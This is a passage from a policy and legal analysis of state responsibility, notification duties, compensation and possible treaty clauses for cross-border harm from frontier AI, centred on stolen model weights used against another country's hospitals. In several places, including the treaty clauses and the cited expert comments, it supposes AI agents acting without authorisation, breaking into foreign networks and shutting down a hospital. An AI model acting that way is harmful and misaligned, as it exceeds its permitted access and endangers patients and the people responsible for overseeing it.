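The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest in some respects. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order a model off the market, but the provider doesn't need its permission beforehand. The provider has to assess risks only "at Union level". Any company that offers a model in Europe, including an American one, must therefore consider harm to Europeans, but even a French company has no equivalent duty to consider harm to Australians. Article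 7 would require EU countries to protect people outside the EU from models made in the EU.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. They must also report certain grave incidents to the state's emergency services office. The Act defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the amount of damage, and doesn't limit these to California. A developer's assessment could therefore include an attack on State B's hospitals, but the Act doesn't require a separate evaluation of harm abroad, and nobody has to send the results to a foreign government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require a licence or consultation with other countries either.

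These laws would still count towards the framework that Article 5 requires. But international law would hold the United States responsible as a whole, so the federal government would have to fill the gaps. If the Articles applied now, the United States would be in breach unless it introduced authorisation for frontier developers within a reasonable time. Governments know this, so those with frontier developers have a strong motive to resist the classification.

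### When almost every state is likely to be affected

The drafters expected most activities to concern a few states, such as those along a river. A stolen model could be used against any of the 193 members of the United Nations. State A can't use geography to narrow down which states are at risk, because the attacker chooses the target.

State A could notify 192 governments by sending a single notice to a competent international organisation, where they could all read it. States may choose how to give notice, and when information may affect many states, the International Law Commission suggests exchanging it through such an organisation.

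Consultation is harder to adapt, since each of the 192 other states could ask for talks, and a rival might do so mainly to slow State A's industry down. State A could propose joint consultations in which governments with similar concerns speak through one delegation. It could also rely on the fact that the Articles require good faith and give no state a veto. These rules would stop a rival from blocking a model altogether, but probably not from wasting a lot of time.

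### When the safeguards are secret

A full account of how a developer guards its weights would help people trying to steal them, and some of the governments entitled to notice may employ such people. Article 14 allows State A to withhold information vital to its national security, industrial secrets and information concerning intellectual property. The state must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm.

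That would often be enough. State B needs to know what sort of attacker the defences should withstand, whether someone independent has tested them, and whether they failed. State A could share all of that without giving thieves much help, because State B doesn't need to know where the cameras are or which employees hold the keys.

The Commission intended Article 14's exception for commercial secrets and national security to be narrow, but most of the important facts about a frontier model fall within it, so State A could withhold nearly everything. State B would find it difficult to tell whether State A was being honestly cautious or hiding a problem. A neutral inspector could help by examining the secret details and reporting only the conclusions, but State A would have to agree to admit one.

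### Six months and 133 days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the United States had notified other countries of the planned next model on the day GPT-5.5 came out, they could have taken up to six months, until 23 October, to respond. Astra would have been in use for 50 days by then.

The six months is a maximum and the waiting periods can overlap, so the mismatch is less serious than it looks. If State A gave notice of each model six months before its planned release, new models could still come out every 133 days, with two notices pending some of the time. The procedure would delay the first model by up to six months but wouldn't add another six months before each later one.

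Early notice may come before the model exists, in which case State B would be responding to a forecast. The most important test results might not be available until a week before release. State A has to pass on relevant data that becomes available later, but State B could fairly complain that it had been asked about a different model.

A better adaptation would be to authorise a training programme instead of each model. State A could send other countries a single notice that a developer planned to train models up to a stated level of capability over the next 18 months, under stated security measures. A model that stayed within those limits would need no new notice, and one that exceeded them would count as a major change and start another waiting period. This fits the wording of Article 6 reasonably well, though it depends on tests that can detect in time when a model has exceeded the limits.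 Urgent security repairs need not wait, because they reduce the risk.

### Who pays the victims?

Even a government that performed all these duties could not rule out an attack. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) deal with the people injured in that situation. They have the same scope as the Prevention Articles, including the requirement of physical consequences, so if frontier AI development falls within the Articles, it also falls within the principles.

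Under Principle 4, each state should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims abroad. The state should make the operator of the activity liable without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases there should also be an industry-wide fund. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available. The principles are not binding, and the Commission didn't try to establish which parts were already customary law, so they are a better guide to what State A should enact than to what State B could sue for.

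The developer should therefore pay even if it took all reasonable care, whereas State A breaches the Articles only if it was careless. The Commission thought it unjust to make victims prove negligence in a complex technology "whose risks and operation the concerned industry closely guards as a secret", a description that fits frontier AI quite well. Victims must still show that the activity caused their loss, and the Commission admits that courts in different countries handle causation unpredictably.

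Theft makes it harder to say who the operator is. The principles define the operator as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident that causes the damage occurs. That is the developer if the incident is the theft, but the gang if it is the later attack on the hospitals, in which case the victims have a claim against people they may never find. The principles allow a state to make someone else liable, and the Commission explains that the aim is to hold liable whoever best controls the risk or is able to pay. State A could therefore settle the question by making the developer liable in its own legislation.

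The developer might still have a defence, because strict liability laws commonly excuse an operator that took all appropriate measures if the damage was wholly the result of someone else's intentional wrong. Poor security would rule out this defence, but a careful developer robbed by a skilled intelligence service might succeed with it and leave the patients without compensation. Under the principles, exceptions have to be consistent with the aim of prompt and adequate compensation, so State A would need a fund or public money for such cases.

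Unauthorised model action fits the definition much better, because the company running the agent controls it, or is at least supposed to. Publishing a model's weights fits worst, because thousands of other people then control the copies, and it would take a specific law to make the developer responsible for what those people do.

### The same word in domestic law

Some American scholars want to make developers strictly liable without relying on international rules. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the modern American term for what older cases called ultrahazardous. Courts already impose strict liability on this basis for blasting with explosives. Under the usual American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous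 if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

This proposal concerns private lawsuits, and it could succeed or fail whether or not the Prevention Articles cover AI. An American court deciding whether a developer is strictly liable would ask whether the injury was physical, as a patient's death is, and would not need to find anything physical about the weights. The developer could answer that good security prevents most thefts, so the risk isn't high enough for strict liability when everyone takes reasonable care.

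The word also has a different effect in the two systems. In domestic law, it makes a company liable even without fault, whereas under the Prevention Articles it only raises the level of care that State A must take. A domestic ruling would still help State B a little, because a government whose own courts had called AI development abnormally dangerous could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

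### Compensation across borders

Foreign victims cannot count on compensation from national courts, because liability rules and insurance markets differ between countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for alternatives in how countries already compensate people for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, and in how they deal with financial crises.

The nuclear conventions are the closest model for State B. They make the reactor's operator liable without fault and direct all claims to that one company, a technique called channelling. Compensation comes from several sources. As Tran describes the Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from the member states together. In the invented attack that killed 10,000 people, this €1.5 billion would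 provide €150,000 for each death, with nothing left for the injured or for repairs to the hospitals.

Tran doubts that channelling would transfer easily to AI, because many companies contribute to a finished product and a small firm at the end of the chain could not bear the loss. This is a good objection when a start-up builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model. It is weaker when frontier weights are stolen, because the few companies that make such models are well known and much richer than the average start-up.

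The vaccine schemes paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines regardless of who was at fault, including in countries with weak courts. A similar scheme could pay State B's patients quickly even if nobody identified the thieves. But Tran points out that governments backed the vaccine schemes because vaccination was a public good, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit. A publicly funded scheme could leave taxpayers covering losses from an activity that profits shareholders. A levy on frontier developers would avoid much of this problem and resemble the industry fund in Principle 4.

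Tran goes too far in writing that the Paris Convention allows no exemption for armed conflict or civil war. The International Law Commission lists the convention's 2004 amending protocol among the instruments that contain such exemptions. This matters for AI because an army or intelligence service might steal a model. If State A copied the nuclear rules, it would have to decide whether the developer must still pay compensation when a foreign state uses the stolen model in a war.

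Time limits would also need changing. Under the Paris Convention, claims for property damage generally expire after ten years. The 2004 protocol extends the limit for personal injury to thirty years because radiation can take decades to make people ill. An attack might come long after a theft, so a time limit for AI claims should run from the attack. Otherwise, some victims could lose their right to compensation before they were injured.

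## Would a new treaty be needed, and what would it have to settle?

State B would probably lose a case about stolen weights unless governments agreed on something new. They could declare that the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, turn the Prevention Articles into a convention that names AI, add a protocol to an existing treaty, or write a separate treaty on AI.

### How other fields filled the gaps

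Governments have often added specific treaties to the general duty of prevention.

| Treaty | Adopted, in force | What triggers the duties | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental assessment | 1991, 1997 | A planned project of a listed type that is likely to cause significant harm across a border | Not mentioned in the definition of an impact |
| Industrial Accidents Convention | 1992, 2000 | A site with at least a listed quantity of a hazardous substance, if an accident could affect another country | Not mentioned in the definition of an accident |
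| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1979, 1987 | The type and quantity of nuclear material | Covers theft and, since 2016, sabotage of nuclear facilities |
| Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety | 2000, 2003 | The movement of a living modified organism across a border | Covers illegal shipments but not use as a weapon |

Espoo and the Industrial Accidents Convention use lists to define their scope. Espoo's list includes thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, so two countries don't have to argue about whether it covers that kind of activity, only about whether a particular station is likely to cause significant harm across the border. The Prevention Articles have no list and use the physical-consequences test to limit their scope. A treaty that named frontier AI could omit that test.

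Lists go out of date. The parties to the Espoo Convention agreed on a longer list in 2004, but it came into force only in 2017. In the meantime, countries could agree among themselves to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed, and an AI treaty would need a similar provision.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the best precedent for dealing with stolen AI model weights. Anyone holding two kilograms of plutonium must meet the strictest level of protection, and nobody has to show how a theft would hurt people abroad. Governments must also make theft a crime and help one another recover stolen material. The original rules on guarding material applied mainly to international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to material used or stored within a country, but it took nearly 11 years to come into force.

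The comparison with plutonium fails in one respect, because a thief can steal model weights by copying them and leave the originals on the developer's disks. An inventory would not reveal the theft, as it would with plutonium. Even if the police recovered a copy, they couldn't be sure it was the only one.

The Cartagena Protocol covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified crops. An exporter normally needs the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. If a government learns of an accidental release that may spread abroad and do significant harm, it must notify the countries at risk. The protocol defines a modified organism by how it was made, so its rules apply before anyone has proved it dangerous. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would work the same way.

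### A declaration

A declaration would be the quickest option, since a group of willing governments could write one in months. In it, they would state clearly that the no-harm rule covers harm from AI, including harm that travels as data. Such a statement is what State B most lacks under customary law.

The new declaration would not bind any state by itself. It would only add to the evidence of what states believe the law requires, and such evidence can take a long time to matter. The International Court of Justice confirmed the duty in the Stockholm Declaration 24 years after that declaration was adopted. The new declaration would count most against the governments that supported it. Finland, France and the Netherlands might well sign, since they already call due diligence an obligation in cyberspace, but that would not help State B much if State A were the United States. A state that consistently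 objects while a customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

A new treaty could model its wording on *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution of the Institute of International Law, a learned society. The resolution restates the duty of prevention in seven short articles for the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Under it, a state that learns of a risk must notify "all other States", and any state may complain of a breach. Both rules would suit frontier AI, because almost any country could be the victim.

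But the Institute is a private body, and it defined the environment by natural elements such as water, air and soil. A declaration on AI would have to come from governments and cover more than the natural environment. It would also leave many practical questions open, such as which models it covered, unless it were much more detailed than declarations usually are.

### A convention based on the Prevention Articles

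A convention would turn the duties of authorisation, notice and consultation into binding law for every country that joined. To cover AI, it would have to exempt AI from Article 1's requirement of physical consequences or rewrite that requirement. If it only named AI in an annex and kept Article 1's present wording, State A could argue that a listed activity must still have physical consequences.

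The General Assembly's legal committee last debated a convention on 19 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT launched. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023), the American delegate was "strongly in favour" of keeping the Articles as non-binding standards. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a convention because courts and governments were already using the texts. Mexico, El Salvador and Portugal wanted a binding text.

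Egypt's delegate also wanted a convention and asked for changes that bear directly on State B's problem. He said that the term "physical consequences" should be clarified, but not whether it should be made wider or narrower. He also said that Article 3 should require states to avoid harm, not merely to try, and that consultations should have a time limit to prevent stalling.

The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports that later speakers were just as divided. Türkiye wanted the Articles to remain guidance. Russia pointed to the lack of consensus and suggested that states use the Articles when making their own agreements. Malaysia complained of a "one-size-fits-all" approach. Sierra Leone's delegate thought the committee's repeated delays reinforced its image as a graveyard for the Commission's work.

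Nobody mentioned AI in this debate. Delegates discussed cyberattacks the same afternoon, but as a threat to embassies. Micronesia, which was open to a convention, described the existing duty as one to prevent "physical harm". So even governments that favor a convention might need persuading that the treaty should cover harm that crosses borders as data.

The committee then adopted, without a vote, a resolution that again commended the Articles to governments, "without prejudice to any future action". The UN General Assembly had taken up the topic every three years since 2007, but this resolution set the next debate for the session that begins in September 2027, five years later.

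The committee can move a Commission draft forward if enough governments want it to. In 2016 the Commission finished a draft on protecting people in disasters. In 2024 the Assembly decided to turn that draft into a binding treaty by the end of 2027, and in April 2026 the committee held a week of working-group meetings on it.

Even then, a convention comes into force only once enough countries have joined it. The Commission completed a draft on shared rivers in 1994, and governments adopted a convention based on it in 1997, which came into force in 2014. If the Prevention Articles took the same 20 years, starting in 2027, the resulting convention would come into force in 2047.

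### A protocol to an existing treaty

A protocol to an existing treaty would save governments from setting up new institutions, but they would first have to find a suitable parent treaty. A protocol usually binds only states that belong to its parent, and most of the candidates lack at least one of the leading AI countries. The United States never joined the biodiversity treaty behind the Cartagena Protocol, so it can't join the protocol either. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the Espoo Convention or the Industrial Accidents Convention.

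Both countries have joined the nuclear convention, and its rules on theft are the closest to what State B wants. But a protocol on computer files would have almost nothing to do with nuclear material, and governments might not want to reopen a treaty that works.

Another option is to add a protocol to the United Nations convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The convention requires states to punish people who break into computers, which would cover many thefts of model weights. A protocol could also require states to make developers protect those weights. But because the convention deals with crime, it would be poorly suited to licensing a lawful industry, or to cases where an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without any criminal directing it.

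The Cartagena Protocol gives an idea of how long a new treaty might take. Governments set up a working group in 1995, failed to agree at a meeting in Cartagena in 1999, and adopted the text in Montreal in January 2000. It came into force in September 2003. Eight years is fairly quick compared with the other treaties, but at the pace OpenAI kept in 2026, a developer could release some 20 generations of models in that time.

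### What AI treaties and proposals cover

The Council of Europe negotiated its convention on AI and human rights in about two years and adopted it in May 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed it that September. The convention requires governments to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no specific rule on protecting model weights or on warning a country at risk.

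The convention also generally leaves out research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a thief might steal a model before its release. The convention doesn't cover national defence either. A protocol could fill these gaps for the countries that joined it, but China hasn't signed the convention.

Private researchers have proposed stricter texts. Most of these rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared these thresholds and found that they ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

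Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) gives the lowest of the figures. Their draft would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above the threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's governance and its information security, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. This is close to what State B needs, because the security audit would take place before any theft and would not depend on how a thief later used the model.

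The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a much tougher agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC". Each country would have to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", whether or not that development had harmed anyone.

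That wording avoids the physical-consequences test, since the duty depends on the activity. But the ceiling is below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. State A's developer could not train a frontier model at all, even though State B only wanted it to be careful.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so their draft would limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations. That would prevent large changes to a published model, but someone could still use it in an attack. The international technical body could also ask for copies of models during and after training. It would have to keep them secure, because each copy is another target for thieves.

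State B would have less say under this agreement than under the Prevention Articles. The United States and China would be the initial members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but State B would not have the right to consultations that a country at risk has under Article 9.

### Three clauses

An AI treaty that dealt with State B's main problems would need at least these three clauses, here in plain words:

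1. **Which models it covers.** This treaty applies to any model whose training uses more than an agreed amount of computing power. It also applies to a smaller model if agreed tests show that it could help someone kill many people or disable essential services. The parties will review the amount and the tests every year.
2. **Theft.** Each party must require developers on its territory to protect these models' weights against outsiders and their own employees, and must warn the other parties promptly if someone steals them. A thief's decision to misuse the weights does not excuse a party that failed to require proper protection.
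3. **Harm abroad.** Each party must take care that the development, storage, use and publication of these models do not cause death, injury, damage to property or serious disruption of essential services in another country. This duty applies even if the harm reaches that country only as data.

The first clause combines compute and capability because each has a weakness. Compute is fairly easy to measure before training starts, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over three years. A threshold fixed at 5 × 10²⁴ would cover today's model but miss the equally capable later one.

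A capability test avoids that problem but usually comes too late to decide whether training may begin. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

The tests are also unreliable. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty should therefore treat a worrying test result as a reason for more care, not as proof that a disaster is likely.

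The clause on theft would settle the argument about the thief's choice. The clause would still need an annex setting the level of protection, because defences that stop a dishonest employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The nuclear convention grades material and sets the level of protection for each grade. A treaty on weights could likewise require the strongest defences only for the most dangerous models.

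The last clause matters most for State B because it applies even if nothing about the weights is physical. It also covers an agent that breaks into a foreign network, and the publication of a model, which the clause on theft would miss. It wouldn't make State A responsible for every effect of AI abroad. For example, if State A's model put translators in State B out of work, their loss would not be one of the listed harms.

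The clauses would give State B much of what it needs, but an actual treaty would also have to adapt the notice and consultation rules for models that could affect every country at once.

### Would a treaty arrive too late?

State A could easily use the dates of the earlier treaties to argue against starting negotiations. Companies could replace their models many times before governments agreed on a definition, and by the time the treaty came into force, its threshold might no longer mean much.

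Governments can move much faster when an accident frightens them. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force in October. The convention was short and dealt with warning other countries, which is much easier to agree on than a licensing system. State B might therefore do well to ask first for a treaty on reporting thefts and rogue agents.

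A treaty can also keep its technical details separate from the parts that every parliament has to approve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Some governments would dislike giving an official that power, but annual reviews alone might be too slow.

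### Could anyone check compliance?

The objection about verification is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find ones with about 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Their draft would therefore require countries to declare clusters larger than 16 chips and put them in monitored buildings. At 2025 prices, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

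Knowing where the chips are would help enforce a limit on training. It would reveal very little about theft of a model's weights, because copying them doesn't require a large data centre. An inspector could check locks, access logs and staff vetting, but could never certify that nobody had stolen a copy. State A would also worry that the inspectors' own governments wanted the weights.

However, State B needs proof that State A took care, which is easier to get than proof that nobody ever copied the file. The nuclear convention doesn't give foreign inspectors a right to enter. Governments have to tell one another what laws they adopt to implement the convention, and they can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for expert reviews. A treaty on weights could work the same way. It would help in countries that want to comply but have weak rules, and would do much less about a government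 that cheats.

### Would a treaty suggest there was no duty before?

A new treaty could also weaken State B's existing claim. State A could argue that governments would not have needed to create a duty to protect model weights if one had already existed. Kenny made a similar point about the proposed treaty on business and human rights, and it has some merit.

An AI treaty could state that it leaves existing duties under customary law unaffected, as Article 18 of the Prevention Articles does. It could also begin by recalling the no-harm rule and describe its own rules as a more detailed version of that rule. A country that stayed outside the treaty would then find it harder to claim that it had no duties.

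That solution works only if governments finish the treaty. If talks began and the leading AI countries rejected a clause on theft, their refusal would be strong evidence against a customary duty. The failed United Nations discussions of due diligence in cyberspace have already given sceptics such evidence. State B should therefore find out privately how much support it has before proposing a conference, and a declaration might be a safer first step.

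### Would the leading states join?

The United States opposed a binding convention in 2022, and an American president normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and quotes an analyst who thought this made it harder for Donald Trump to keep his promises to Beijing.

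China has its own reasons for caution, since it might see a limit on computing power as another way to preserve the American lead. Days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad.

A treaty without the United States and China would still cover developers and foreign-owned data centres in its member states. It might also set a standard that American and Chinese firms had to meet to work there. But if State A were the United States, the treaty would not bind its government, so for State B it would be a poor substitute.

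The United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidents. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), Washington did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would have to share.

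Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shutting down a hospital. This closely resembles State B's case, except that no thief is involved.

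In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese governments were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges might produce the shared tests that a treaty would need, but would not oblige anyone to use those tests.

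Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep it "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither statement covers how a civilian company protects its model weights.

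The Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that they were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could sustain.

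The United Nations gives smaller countries a place in discussions of AI, but not yet in treaty talks. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments and others exchange views, but neither can adopt binding rules.

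As of December 2026, the nearest thing to an agreed duty to warn another country about an AI accident is a channel between the United States and China. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Australia, that arrangement would not require the United States to tell the Australian government.
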